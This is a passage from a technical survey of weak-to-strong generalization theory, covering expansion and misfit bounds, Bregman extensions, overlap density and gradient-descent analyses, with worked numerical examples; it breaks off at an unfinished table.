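The student is the classifier that disagrees least with the supervisor on the source domain, among all classifiers whose inconsistency, measured here over both domains, is at most μ. The limit μ has to be high enough to admit the true labelling. The main theorem then gives

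target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ,

where r is the largest ratio between the share of the target domain that lies in T<sub>i</sub> and the share of the source domain that lies in S<sub>i</sub>.

The proof first shows that the student gives nearly every pair a single label. If the student labels a minority of a pair differently from the rest, the minority's neighbourhood extends beyond the minority, so the student must be inconsistent somewhere along that border. Its total inconsistency is at most μ, so these minorities must be small. The proof then shows that the single label is usually correct. Giving a whole pair the wrong label would add at least γ to the student's disagreement with the supervisor on S<sub>i</sub>. The student could avoid this added disagreement by choosing the true labelling, so it can get only a few pairs wrong.

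Suppose a task has two labels and the supervisor is right on 80% of every S<sub>i</sub>, so γ is 0.6. Let r be 1 and c be 1.5, a factor Cai and colleagues take from Wei and colleagues' example of normally distributed clusters. That factor was too small for Wei and colleagues' own theorem, but here it gives a target error of at most 6.7% if μ is 0.1%. If μ is 1%, the bound is 67%, which is useless. So the theorem allows many wrong labels but very little inconsistency. With any positive margin, the bound falls to zero as μ does.

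Cai and colleagues also allow S<sub>i</sub> and T<sub>i</sub> to be too far apart to be neighbours, as long as a third set of unlabelled inputs connects them. For example, photographs of other breeds might link the poodles to the Labradors.

They tested the idea on an image task in which the two domains contain different subclasses of the same broad classes. A model trained only on source images classified 56.7% of target images correctly. Training that also encouraged consistent answers on images from both domains raised this to 72.6%, while the better of two methods for making the domains look alike reached 64.0%. All the models started from the same pretrained representation. The experiment supports the claim that consistency carries labels to new subpopulations. However, the source labels came with the dataset rather than from a weak supervisor, so it doesn't test how well this works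 when many of the labels are wrong.

### The theorem of Lang and colleagues for uncovered inputs

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 doesn't prescribe a training method, and it takes the supervisor's local error rate into account directly. For one part of the input space, let α and d be the local error rate and the student's disagreement with the pseudolabels on covered inputs, as before, and let ρ now be the share of uncovered inputs at which the student is not robust. The theorem has three conditions:

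- Take any set of uncovered inputs on which some available student is wrong and robust. If it makes up a share u of the uncovered inputs, and u is above q, it has neighbours among more than a share cu of the correctly labelled inputs.
- Any set of uncovered inputs on which some available student is right and robust has neighbours among the wrongly labelled inputs to the same extent.
- The sum d + ρ is below c(1 − q − α).

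The student's error on uncovered inputs is then at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × ρ + max(q, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

Suppose 2% of the pseudolabels are wrong, c is 0.9 and the student disagrees with 5% of the pseudolabels. If the student is robust everywhere and q is negligible, the bound is (0.05 − 0.018)/(0.9 × 0.96), or about 3.7%.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 covered inputs, 20 of them mislabelled, and 1,000 uncovered inputs. The student disagrees with 50 pseudolabels. Suppose also that it is wrong on 50 uncovered inputs, or 5% of them.

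1. These 50 have neighbours among at least 4.5% of the 980 correctly labelled inputs, which is about 44. The student is robust, so it is wrong on those 44 too and disagrees with their correct pseudolabels.
2. The 950 uncovered inputs that it gets right have neighbours among at least 85.5% of the 20 mislabelled inputs, which is about 17. The student is right on those 17 and disagrees with their wrong pseudolabels.
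3. That makes about 61 disagreements, but the student has only 50.

If it is wrong on 37 uncovered inputs instead, the same count gives about 33 + 17 = 50, so it can get at most 37 wrong.

The second step explains the odd requirement that uncovered inputs have wrongly labelled neighbours. These neighbours show that some of the student's disagreements with the supervisor are corrections, though they don't help it learn the right answer. The more of the 50 disagreements are corrections, the fewer can be errors. Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that assumes only correctly labelled neighbours. That theorem must allow for all 50 disagreements being errors, and its bound for a fully robust student is the larger of q and d/(c(1 − α)). The comparison below keeps 2% wrong labels and 5% disagreement.

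| c | Theorem 4.2 | Correctly labelled neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 24.0% | 25.5% |

The difference is modest here because the supervisor makes few mistakes. If 20% of the pseudolabels are wrong and the student disagrees with 20% of all pseudolabels, Theorem 4.2 still gives a bound of 3.7% at c = 0.9, but the weaker theorem gives 27.8%.

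Blum and Mitchell's result is a special case in which two web pages are neighbours if they have the same text. A student that sees only the text gives neighbours the same label, so it is perfectly robust. Because the two views are independent, c is 1 and q is 0, and the bound reduces to (d − α)/(1 − 2α). Lang and colleagues' version also covers views that depend on each other and students that are not perfectly robust.

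### Uncovered regions without labelled neighbours

Sets smaller than q need not expand. The error bound can never fall below q, because the student might be wrong on a set that small without affecting its agreement with the supervisor.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 uncovered inputs are film reviews in Finnish, no Finnish review has a pseudolabel, and neighbours are paraphrases in the same language. A student could consistently mislabel all the Finnish reviews without adding any disagreements. If such a student is available, these 100 reviews are a set of mistakes with no labelled neighbours, so expansion can hold only if q is at least 10%, which raises the bound from 3.7% to at least 10%.

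The definition implies that q may have to be higher still. Suppose the other 900 uncovered reviews are spread evenly, so that any tenth of them has neighbours among exactly a tenth of the labelled reviews. A set of the 100 Finnish reviews and 100 others makes up 20% of the uncovered inputs but has neighbours among only 11% of the labelled ones, a factor of 0.56. If students can be wrong on any such set, keeping c at 0.9 requires a q of about 53%. Lowering c to 0.32 allows a q of about 14%. The bound is then also about 14%, roughly the best Theorem 4.2 can give in this case.

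The student may still get the Finnish reviews right. A multilingual model may give a review and its translation the same label. We can then count translations as neighbours, so the Finnish reviews are no longer isolated. The neighbourhoods have to match the ways the student is consistent.

Theorem 4.2 also requires labelled neighbours to be direct neighbours. An uncovered input whose neighbours are all uncovered counts as isolated, even if a chain of uncovered inputs connects it to a labelled one. Cai and colleagues' theorem allows such chains, but it requires training that enforces consistency on the unlabelled inputs along the way.

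### Earlier bounds on uncovered inputs

Theorem 4.2 sets no minimum for the share of inputs the supervisor covers. Suppose the supervisor covers 40% of each of two equally common classes and mislabels 2% of what it covers. The bound of Fu and colleagues then allows an error of 63% over all inputs. Of that, 60 points come from the uncovered inputs, where flipping a coin would produce half as many errors.

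The bound is so high because it depends on how much information the supervisor's output gives about the true label. An abstention gives none, so the estimated probability of each class is one half, while the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The bound adds these two differences of one half, which makes a full error for every uncovered input. If c is 0.9 among covered inputs too, Lang and colleagues' two theorems together limit the error over all inputs to about 3.6% with the figures from the earlier example (5% disagreement and full robustness).

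Wei and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 takes neighbours into account, but it requires coverage of at least two thirds because it counts abstentions as errors. Even if the supervisor labels 80% of inputs and gets only 2% of those labels wrong, 21.6% of all inputs count as mislabelled, and the theorem's best possible bound on the student's overall error is 11.9%.

In domain adaptation, an influential bound from Ben-David and colleagues applies even when the source and target domains don't overlap. It says the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a measure of the distance between the domains, and the lowest combined error that any available classifier achieves on both. The distance is small if each available classifier makes mistakes about equally often in the two domains. Lang and colleagues observe that expansion and robustness have roughly this effect, since a student that is wrong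 on many uncovered inputs must also be wrong on many covered ones. Their theorem adds a correction for wrong labels in the source domain, where a student that agrees with the supervisor may be repeating its mistakes.

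## Proofs that a student drops the errors it cannot represent

Suppose the price of a house depends only on its floor area, and 20% of houses of every size have red doors. A supervisor estimates prices correctly, except that it overvalues houses with red doors by $100,000. A student trains on these estimates, but its representation of a house contains only the floor area. It can't tell which houses have red doors, so it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistake. The closest it can get is to add the average overestimate, $20,000, to every price.

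In units of $100,000, the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.2 × 1² = 0.2. The student is off by 0.2 on every house, so its mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04.

An expansion theory could also describe this case by treating houses with the same floor area as neighbours. Misfit theories rely only on the student's class, which is the set of functions it can express, so they don't need neighbourhoods.

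### The theorem of Charikar and colleagues

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a pretrained student as two parts. A fixed representation turns each input into a list of numbers, and a simple function, usually linear, turns that list into a prediction. Fine-tuning changes only the simple function. The supervisor can be any function.

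The predictions are numbers rather than classes. Let y be the true function, ỹ the supervisor and f the trained student, and let ‖a − b‖² be the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs. Theorem 1 has three assumptions:

- The student's class is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions of a fixed representation form a convex class.
- The class contains the true function. Researchers call this realizability.
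- The student is the member of its class closest to the supervisor, measured over all inputs and not just a training sample.

The theorem then says that

‖f − y‖² ≤ ‖ỹ − y‖² − ‖f − ỹ‖²,

or in words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In the house example, the student differs from the supervisor by 0.2 on 80% of houses and by 0.8 on the other 20%, so the misfit is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The theorem limits the student's error to 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is exactly what it is.

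Greater disagreement with the supervisor implies a larger gain in Charikar and colleagues' result but worsens the bound in Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. The two are compatible because they make different assumptions about the student. Lang and colleagues' theorem allows any student that meets its conditions, so extra disagreement may consist of new mistakes. Charikar and colleagues' student already fits the supervisor as closely as its class permits, so its remaining disagreement shows how far the supervisor lies from the class. Extra disagreement caused by fitting the labels badly would not count as improvement.

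### The proof

The proof treats training as a projection: the student is the point in a convex set that lies nearest to a point outside it.

1. Write y − ỹ as (y − f) + (f − ỹ) and square it. On average, this gives ‖ỹ − y‖² = ‖f − y‖² + ‖f − ỹ‖² + 2K, where K is the average of (y − f)(f − ỹ). The theorem follows if K is not negative.
2. Move a small step from the student towards the truth, to f + t(y − f) with t between 0 and 1. The class contains both f and y and is convex, so it contains this function too.
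3. No member of the class is closer to the supervisor than f, so the step can't reduce the distance to ỹ. The squared distance changes by 2tK + t²‖y − f‖², which therefore can't be negative.
4. Divide by t to get 2K + t‖y − f‖² ≥ 0. This holds for every t, however small, so K can't be negative.

Geometrically, the lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the class consists of all linear functions of the representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's gain equals the misfit.

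The second step uses both convexity and realizability. If either fails, the path from the student to the truth might leave the class, and the proof would not cover that case.

### An average that can hide losses

The theorem concerns the average error over all inputs. In the house example, the supervisor is off by $100,000 on houses with red doors, while the student is off by $20,000. But the student is also off by $20,000 on each of the other 80% of houses, which the supervisor valued perfectly, so the supervisor is the better choice for anyone who asks only about those houses.

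Applying the theorem to each group of houses separately doesn't help. The third step of the proof requires the student to be the closest fit under the same average that measures its error. A student that is the closest fit overall need not be the closest fit within each group.

The theorem still holds if most labels are wrong, unlike the majority argument behind expansion theories. If 60% of houses had red doors, the supervisor's mean squared error would be 0.6 and the student's would be 0.36. But the student would be $60,000 off on every house, including the 40% that the supervisor valued correctly.

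A richer representation can also remove the gain. If the student's representation included the colour of the door, the student could match the supervisor perfectly, so the misfit would be zero and the student would repeat the whole mistake.

### Finite data and imperfect students

Theorem 2 relaxes two assumptions. The student now trains on n pseudolabels instead of the whole population, and its class need not contain the true function. Let ε be the lowest squared error that any member of the class achieves. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

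student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)<sup>1/4</sup>) + O((log(1/δ)/n)<sup>1/4</sup>),

where C measures the complexity of the class and O(·) hides constant factors. The last two terms shrink slowly, since halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

The first extra term can be large even for a good student. With unlimited data, Charikar and colleagues' proof adds at least 2ε + 2√(ε × supervisor error) to the bound. If the supervisor's error is 0.2 and ε is only 0.01, this is about 0.11, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is greater than about 0.11, which is more than half of the supervisor's error.

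Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among students trained by different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest supervisor error minus misfit. This mostly worked on their molecular data, but the difference was negative for some supervisors. A squared error cannot be negative, so the extra terms must have mattered in those cases.

### When the dropped part was true

Now suppose that red doors really do add $100,000 to the price, so the supervisor is right about every house. The student is trained on the same labels as before, so it learns the same function and has the same misfit of 0.16. But the supervisor's error is now zero, and the student's is 0.16 because the part of the labels it dropped was correct.

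Theorem 1 excludes this case by assuming realizability. Charikar and colleagues write that any misfit is then "in the correct direction". They also simulated the reverse, in which a model with a poor representation learned from one with a good representation. In that simulation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for students that fit a linear class by least squares:

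gain = misfit − 2 × average of y(ỹ − f).

The last average measures how far the dropped part, ỹ − f, agrees with the truth. Calculating it requires true labels. Without them, if ε is known, the gain must still lie between misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) and misfit + 2√(ε × misfit). An improvement is therefore certain only if the misfit is more than four times ε.

Li and Cai construct a case in which both extremes are possible. An input consists of three coin flips u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, but the student's representation contains only u and z. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and drops v, which leaves a misfit of 1.

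- If the truth is ½u + v, the dropped part was correct, and the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's (4.25 against 3.25).
- If the truth is −½u − v, the dropped part was wrong, and the student's error is 3 lower (8.25 against 11.25).

The inputs, the labels and the trained student are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them. Any method that uses such data to predict whether the student improves must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

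### Supervisors with equal errors and students with unequal ones

For the same type of student, Li and Cai divide the supervisor's squared error into two parts. The student can represent the transmitted part and copies it in full. It can't represent the filtered part, and drops it. Then

student error = ε + transmitted error,

gain = filtered error − ε.

The student still has an error of ε, because it also drops the part of the truth that it can't represent. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore helps only if the student filters out more than ε of the supervisor's error.

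Li and Cai set ε to 2 and take two supervisors with squared errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5. Each supervisor's error lies in a single direction, and the student can represent only one of the two directions. A separate copy of the student trains on each supervisor. Because the student drops the error in the direction it cannot represent, the two copies have an average error of 3 or 6, depending on which direction that is.

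| | Student of the supervisor with error 8 | Student of the supervisor with error 2 | Average student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student can represent only the smaller error | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Student can represent only the larger error | 10 | 2 | 6 |

In the first row, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. Its error is four times as large, but the student filters out all of it. In the second row, the student trained by the same supervisor is worse than the supervisor.

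The student's error is hard to predict from the supervisor's accuracy alone. If the supervisor's error is 5 and ε is 2, the student's error can be anything from 2 to 7. Li and Cai prove that this remains true even if one knows how the errors of several supervisors correlate, provided there are enough dimensions both inside and outside the student's class.

This matters when a developer combines supervisors by averaging their labels. Suppose two supervisors make uncorrelated errors. The first has a squared error of 10.1, of which the student would copy 0.1, and the second has a squared error of 1.1, of which it would copy 1. The averaged labels are most accurate when the second supervisor gets about 90% of the weight, but the student then copies an error of 0.81. The student copies the least error, 0.09, when the first supervisor gets about 91% of the weight.

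Finding the better weights requires some true labels. With k supervisors, Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed grows at most in proportion to k − 1, however large the student's representation is. But labeling inputs at random can miss a small region where one supervisor is much better than the others. With 100 random labels, the chance of missing a region that contains 1% of inputs is 37%.

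The exact division into transmitted and filtered error also depends on how the student trains. Li and Cai prove that this division holds for every target and every error only if training is a projection. With other training methods, a wrong label can produce a better prediction than a correct one. For example, if the true value is 1 and a heavily regularized student predicts half of each label, the correct label leads it to predict ½. A wrong label of 2 leads it to predict 1, which is correct.

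### From numbers to classes

Theorem 1 doesn't cover classification, where models usually predict a probability for each class and train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem's projection argument to Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For classification, the argument shows that the student's cross-entropy on the true labels is lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL misfit.

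The result has three restrictions. First, the theorem needs the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one used in standard training, and the divergence isn't symmetric. If the supervisor assigns 99% to a class and the student assigns 50%, the standard direction gives a penalty of 0.64 and the reverse direction gives 1.61. The reverse direction therefore penalizes the student more for assigning lower probability to a class the supervisor is confident about, even when the supervisor is wrong.

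Ordinary linear classifiers that output probabilities don't form a convex class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by training a weighted average of k such classifiers on the same representation. This adds an error term of order √(c/k), where c is the number of classes.

Third, the theorem guarantees lower cross-entropy but not higher accuracy, because a student could become less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them. The theorem still assumes realizability. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on real data, this assumption failed, and the gain was smaller than the misfit.

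Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor realizability. They treat the supervisor as random, because a different training sample would have produced a different supervisor, and average over all the supervisors and students that could have resulted. Their bound has the same form as Theorem 1 plus a residual term. For squared error, the residual is

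2 × √(student error) × √(average squared distance between the student and its posterior mean supervisor).

The posterior mean supervisor is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to a given student. If the student matches that average, the residual is zero and the gain equals the full misfit. Xu and colleagues prove that in one regression model, a large enough student comes close to matching the average while the misfit stays above zero.

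Averaging removes only the errors that differ between supervisors. Suppose every supervisor has a squared error of 0.2, half from a mistake they all share and half from independent noise. A student that learns their average drops the noise but keeps the shared mistake, so its error is 0.1.

For one fixed supervisor, such as a rule or a particular person, the posterior mean supervisor is the supervisor itself, and the residual becomes 2√(student error × misfit). The bound then guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is more than four times the student's error. The result is therefore strongest for errors that come from chance in the supervisor's training, and weak for errors that come from a fixed gap in its knowledge.

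Xu and colleagues also find that reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the training loss, is less sensitive to low-confidence supervision. If the supervisor assigns 50% to each of two classes, this loss is the same whatever the student predicts, so the label has no influence on training. A supervisor whose confidence is near 50% on the inputs where it is unreliable could therefore come close to abstaining on them.

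Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's improvement, measured by KL divergence, is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the supervisor. Training reduces this disagreement, so training for too long can eliminate the possible improvement.

### Which errors a representation transmits

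Charikar and colleagues' theorem allows any supervisor, so it doesn't explain where the supervisor's errors come from. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the supervisor its own representation and trace its errors from that representation to the student.

They divide each representation into a principal part, whose patterns in a sample reflect the whole population, and a remainder that behaves like noise. Only what a model learns through the principal part affects its predictions on new inputs. Let P<sub>w</sub> be the operation that keeps the part of a set of labels that the supervisor can express through its principal part, and let P<sub>s</sub> be the same operation for the student. Let **y** be the list of true labels for the student's n training inputs. Theorem 3.8 says that the average squared difference between the student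 and the ceiling model, which trains on true labels, is approximately

‖P<sub>s</sub>(I − P<sub>w</sub>)**y**‖² / n.

Here I − P<sub>w</sub> leaves what the supervisor can't learn, which is the source of its errors. P<sub>s</sub> then keeps the part of those errors that the student can learn, and the student falls short of the ceiling model only by that part.

Their example shows how a student can copy one part of a supervisor's error and avoid the rest. The true label y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor's only useful feature is a noisy version of y, √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1. The best prediction from this feature is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which shrinks the true value to 0.6 of its size and adds noise.

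| | Error from caution | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Student | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

The student's useful feature is y itself. The student can represent the 0.6y part of the supervisor's label, so it reproduces the 0.6 scaling, but it can't represent the ζ part on new inputs. Judged by sign alone, the supervisor is wrong about 22% of the time and the student almost never, since 0.6y has the same sign as y.

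In this example the student fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. Its representation contains many other features that are pure noise, and with enough of them it can memorize ζ for every training example. These features have almost no effect on new inputs, so the memorized errors barely affect the student's predictions there. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

Xue and colleagues object that Lang and colleagues' theory covers only students that fail to fit the wrong labels. That fairly describes how the theory explains correction, but Theorem 4.1 defines disagreement over all covered inputs, not only the training set. A student that memorizes its training labels but disagrees with the supervisor elsewhere could therefore still meet the theorem's conditions.

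### What the supervisor leaves out

A supervisor can also err by omitting a relevant feature. Suppose that house prices depend on floor area and distance to the river, but the supervisor's representation contains only floor area. If the two features are unrelated, the supervisor's estimates carry no information about distance to the river. A student whose representation contains both features will still give that distance no weight, because this best fits the supervisor's labels.

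Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse this kind of setting with linear models. The supervisor and the student each receive certain combinations of a common set of features, and both train by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each example. Wu and colleagues bound the student's error by dividing it into three parts: the mismatch between the supervisor's features and the student's, the supervisor's training noise that reaches the student, and the student's own training error.

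A student trained by gradient descent can learn the main pattern in the supervisor's labels without picking up all the noise from the supervisor's training, because gradient descent quickly learns the directions in which inputs vary a lot and barely learns the others. Wu and colleagues call this spectral denoising, and describe the student as recovering what the supervisor would have learned under ideal conditions.

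Their setup also implies a limit on the student. If the student's features include all of the supervisor's, the student learns exactly the supervisor's function, even with unlimited pseudolabels from an ideally trained supervisor. For example, suppose floor area accounts for 80% of the variance in prices and the river for 20%, with a total variance of 1. A supervisor that ignores the river has an error of at least 0.2, and training noise might raise this to 0.3. A student that removes all the noise still has an error of 0.2. True labels would bring its error to zero, so its PGR, calculated from squared errors, is at most one third.

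The student in Xue and colleagues' example did better than an ideally trained supervisor because its features didn't include the supervisor's noisy feature, so it couldn't express ζ. The supervisor's lack of information still hurt the student, since it made the supervisor's predictions too cautious.

### A student with no advantage over its supervisor

In most of these results, the student has a better representation than its supervisor, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that it doesn't need one. The paper's supervisor and student are both linear models with the same p features and training rule. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs. Each trains until it fits its labels exactly, choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients if there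 are several.

The student's class contains the supervisor, so with unlimited data the misfit is zero and Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee any gain. But when the number of inputs, m, is less than p, the labels don't determine all of the student's coefficients. Training projects the supervisor's coefficients onto the directions that the m inputs span and removes their components in the other directions.

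An example with two features shows how this can help. The first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.04. The true coefficients are (1, 0), but the supervisor has learned (1, 1), so its error is 0.04.

| Inputs the student sees | Student's coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 |
| One, at (1, 0.2) | (1.15, 0.23) | 0.026 |
| Two in different directions | (1, 1) | 0.04 |

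With no inputs the student learns nothing, and with two it copies the supervisor. With one typical input it keeps most of the signal and loses most of the mistake. (An unusual input could give a worse result, so the theorem considers the average over random inputs.)

Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which values of m help when the variances of the features fall off as a power law. If the exponent is at most 2, the student beats its supervisor for every m below p. If the exponent is larger, the student does so for only some of these values, which can form two separate intervals depending on the noise.

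They then give the student more features than the supervisor, drawn at random. Either pseudolabels or the student's features can then be the limiting resource, which they call the active bottleneck. When pseudolabels are scarcer, the student improves on its supervisor only within a limited range of m. When features are scarcer, the student needs a minimum number of them to improve on its supervisor, and additional pseudolabels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage.

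A small training sample can filter out much of the supervisor's noise in minor features, but it leaves most of a mistake about a major one. In the example with two features, the supervisor's mistake was in the feature that varies little. If the mistake were in the first feature instead, with coefficients of (1.5, 0), the supervisor's error would be 0.25, and training on the same single input would reduce it only to 0.20.

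## Proofs for supervisors that know the easy patterns only

Suppose some film reviews are in English, some are in Finnish, and some give the same opinion in both languages. The supervisor reads only English and guesses on reviews written only in Finnish. The student can learn either language. English wording is an easy pattern, which both models can use, and Finnish wording is a hard pattern, which only the student can use.

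The bilingual reviews let the student learn the hard pattern from a supervisor that can't detect it. Suppose the word "surkea" (Finnish for "lousy") appears in 20 bilingual reviews and 100 Finnish-only ones, all of them negative. The supervisor uses the English to label 19 of the 20 bilingual reviews negative. It guesses on the other 100 and labels 50 of them negative. That makes 69 negative labels and 51 positive ones. If the student has to give every review with this word the same label, negative fits the supervisor's labels best, so the student gets all 120 right. Without the bilingual reviews, the labels would be split evenly and the student would learn nothing about the word.

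### Overlap density

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala call an input easy-only, hard-only or overlap, depending on whether it contains the easy pattern, the hard pattern or both. The overlap density of a data source is the share of its inputs that contain both. The supervisor's error rate is ε₁ on easy-only and overlap inputs, and a much higher ε₂ on hard-only inputs. They argue that the student can learn the hard pattern only from overlap inputs, because the labels of hard-only inputs are so unreliable. How well it learns therefore depends on the number of overlap inputs, not on the size of the whole dataset.

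Their main theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' proof about covered inputs. The correct labels now lie on overlap inputs, and the wrong labels they repair lie on hard-only inputs. A Finnish-only review might be a neighbour of the bilingual review that contains the same Finnish text. Expansion requires that sets of correctly labelled overlap inputs have enough neighbours among the mislabelled hard-only ones, with a factor c as before. Let d be the share of hard-only inputs on which the student disagrees with the supervisor. Let u be the share of correctly labelled overlap inputs on which it disagrees, plus the share at which it isn't robust. Then

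student error on hard-only inputs ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − u).

For example, suppose the supervisor mislabels 400 of the 1,000 hard-only inputs in one class, and c = 0.9. Suppose also that the student is right and robust on all the correctly labelled overlap inputs and disagrees with 400 of the hard-only labels. By expansion, it corrects at least 360 of the 400 wrong labels. At most 40 of its disagreements can then be new errors, and it copies at most 40 of the supervisor's errors, so its error rate is at most 8%, compared with the supervisor's 40%. With c = 0.5, the same calculation gives a bound of 40%, which guarantees no improvement.

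The proof relies heavily on the requirement that the student be robust. A student that judged bilingual reviews by their English alone would fit their labels perfectly, but its answer could change if someone deleted the English.

Overlap density does not appear in the bound. Expansion compares shares of sets, so c can be the same whether overlap inputs make up half of the population or 1%. Density affects whether training on a finite sample produces a student that uses the hard pattern, but the theorem applies only once such a student exists.

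A second theorem applies to supervisors that abstain on hard-only inputs. It has the same form as Lang and colleagues' weaker theorem for uncovered inputs, with overlap inputs serving as the correctly labelled neighbours.

### Finding overlap inputs

Datasets don't record which patterns each input contains, so Shin and colleagues estimate this. They first label inputs as hard-only if the supervisor has low confidence on them. They then label a remaining input as overlapping if its representation resembles that of some hard-only input, since both should contain the hard pattern. They set the confidence and similarity thresholds with a method that looks for abrupt changes in the sorted scores.

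They tested this on 19 language tasks, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The estimated overlap density ranged from 13% on PAWS, a test of recognizing paraphrases, to 77% on Amazon product reviews. For each task they built training sets of equal size, varying the share of overlap inputs from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with this share. With few overlap inputs, some students did worse than their supervisor, and with many, some came close to a student trained on true labels. Results were similar on nine tasks where the supervisor combined several crude label sources.

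More accurate labels could also explain this result, apart from the proposed mechanism. The method sorts inputs partly by the supervisor's confidence, so a training set with more overlap inputs probably also has more accurate labels. An experiment on artificial data separates the two explanations. The supervisor saw only 20 easy features, while the student also saw 20 hard ones. Adding overlap inputs raised the student's accuracy mainly on hard-only inputs. Adding easy-only or hard-only inputs did not, even though the easy-only labels were just as accurate as the overlap labels.

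On the artificial data, accuracy dropped sharply when 30% or more of the supposed overlap inputs were really easy-only, because the student relied too much on the easy features.

Shin and colleagues also use their estimates to choose where to collect data. Their algorithm draws one batch from every source, then repeatedly picks the source with the highest value of

estimated overlap density + √(2 log T / n),

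where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of batches already drawn from that source. The second term favours sources with few batches, so one unlucky batch doesn't rule a source out. In their test on language tasks, two sources had densities of 90% and 10%, and T was 25. If the estimates were exact, the formula would select the richer source 21 times out of 25, while random choice would do so 12 or 13 times. The selected data produced better students than random choice on tasks such as the Amazon reviews. Shin and colleagues don't expect this everywhere, since the method can't help if a task has few overlap inputs or if the estimates are too noisy. With five artificial sources, four with densities of 5% to 20% and one of 80%, the algorithm increasingly chose the richest.

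### A linear supervisor and a nonlinear student

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses training itself and proves when gradient descent finds a student that uses the hard pattern. Its inputs are artificial images made of three patches, two with signals that indicate the label and one with random noise. Each label has an easy signal, which always looks the same, and a hard signal, which comes in two opposite forms, like a photograph and its negative.

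The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to every patch and adds up the responses. If the filter responds positively to one form of a hard signal, it responds just as negatively to the other. On images with only hard signals, the supervisor is therefore right exactly half the time. The student has many filters and sets negative responses to zero, so separate filters can detect the two forms without cancelling each other out.

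In the simulations, 40% of images are easy-only, 30% are hard-only and 30% contain both signals. A hard-only image contains two hard signals and an overlap image contains one. In 100 typical images, hard signals appear 30 times in overlap images, nearly always with a correct label, and 60 times in hard-only images, where half the labels are wrong. In total, they appear about 60 times with a correct label and 30 times with a wrong one, so the student's filters at first learn the right meaning. Without the overlap images, hard signals would appear with correct and wrong labels equally often, 30 times each.

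The proof requires overlap images to outnumber hard-only ones by a large constant factor, but in the simulations the effect can also occur when the two are equally common.

What happens next depends on the number of pseudolabels. In the data-scarce regime, the student eventually fits every pseudolabel, including the wrong ones, largely by memorizing the noise patches. This does little harm if the student has also learned the hard signals, which requires

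n × p² > a threshold,

where n is the number of pseudolabels and p is the share of overlap images. The threshold depends on the strength of the signals and the noise. Below a similar threshold, the student's error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only images, however long it trains. Because p is squared, halving the share of overlap images means that the student needs four times as many pseudolabels.

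In the data-abundant regime, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student predicts the true label of every training image, so it disagrees with the supervisor on exactly the images the supervisor mislabelled. At that point, it also makes almost no errors on new images.

The simulations match this account. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate. With 75 pseudolabels, the student fitted all of them but was about as accurate as the supervisor on new images. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, when it still agreed with only about as many pseudolabels as were correct, and further training made it less accurate.

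### Why overtraining undoes the correction

Gradient descent gives the most weight to the examples that the student fits worst. With the loss that Oh and colleagues use, an example's weight is 1/(1 + e<sup>m</sup>), where m is the student's score for the given label. At the start of training, all scores are close to zero, so every example has a weight of about one half.

Suppose the student now scores 5 in favour of the true label on overlap images, where it can use both signals, and 1 on hard-only images. The overlap images now have almost no weight. Hard-only images have a weight of 0.73 if their labels are wrong and 0.27 if they are correct. The total weights for the 90 hard signals in 100 images are as follows.

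| Where the hard signal appears | Effect at the start | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
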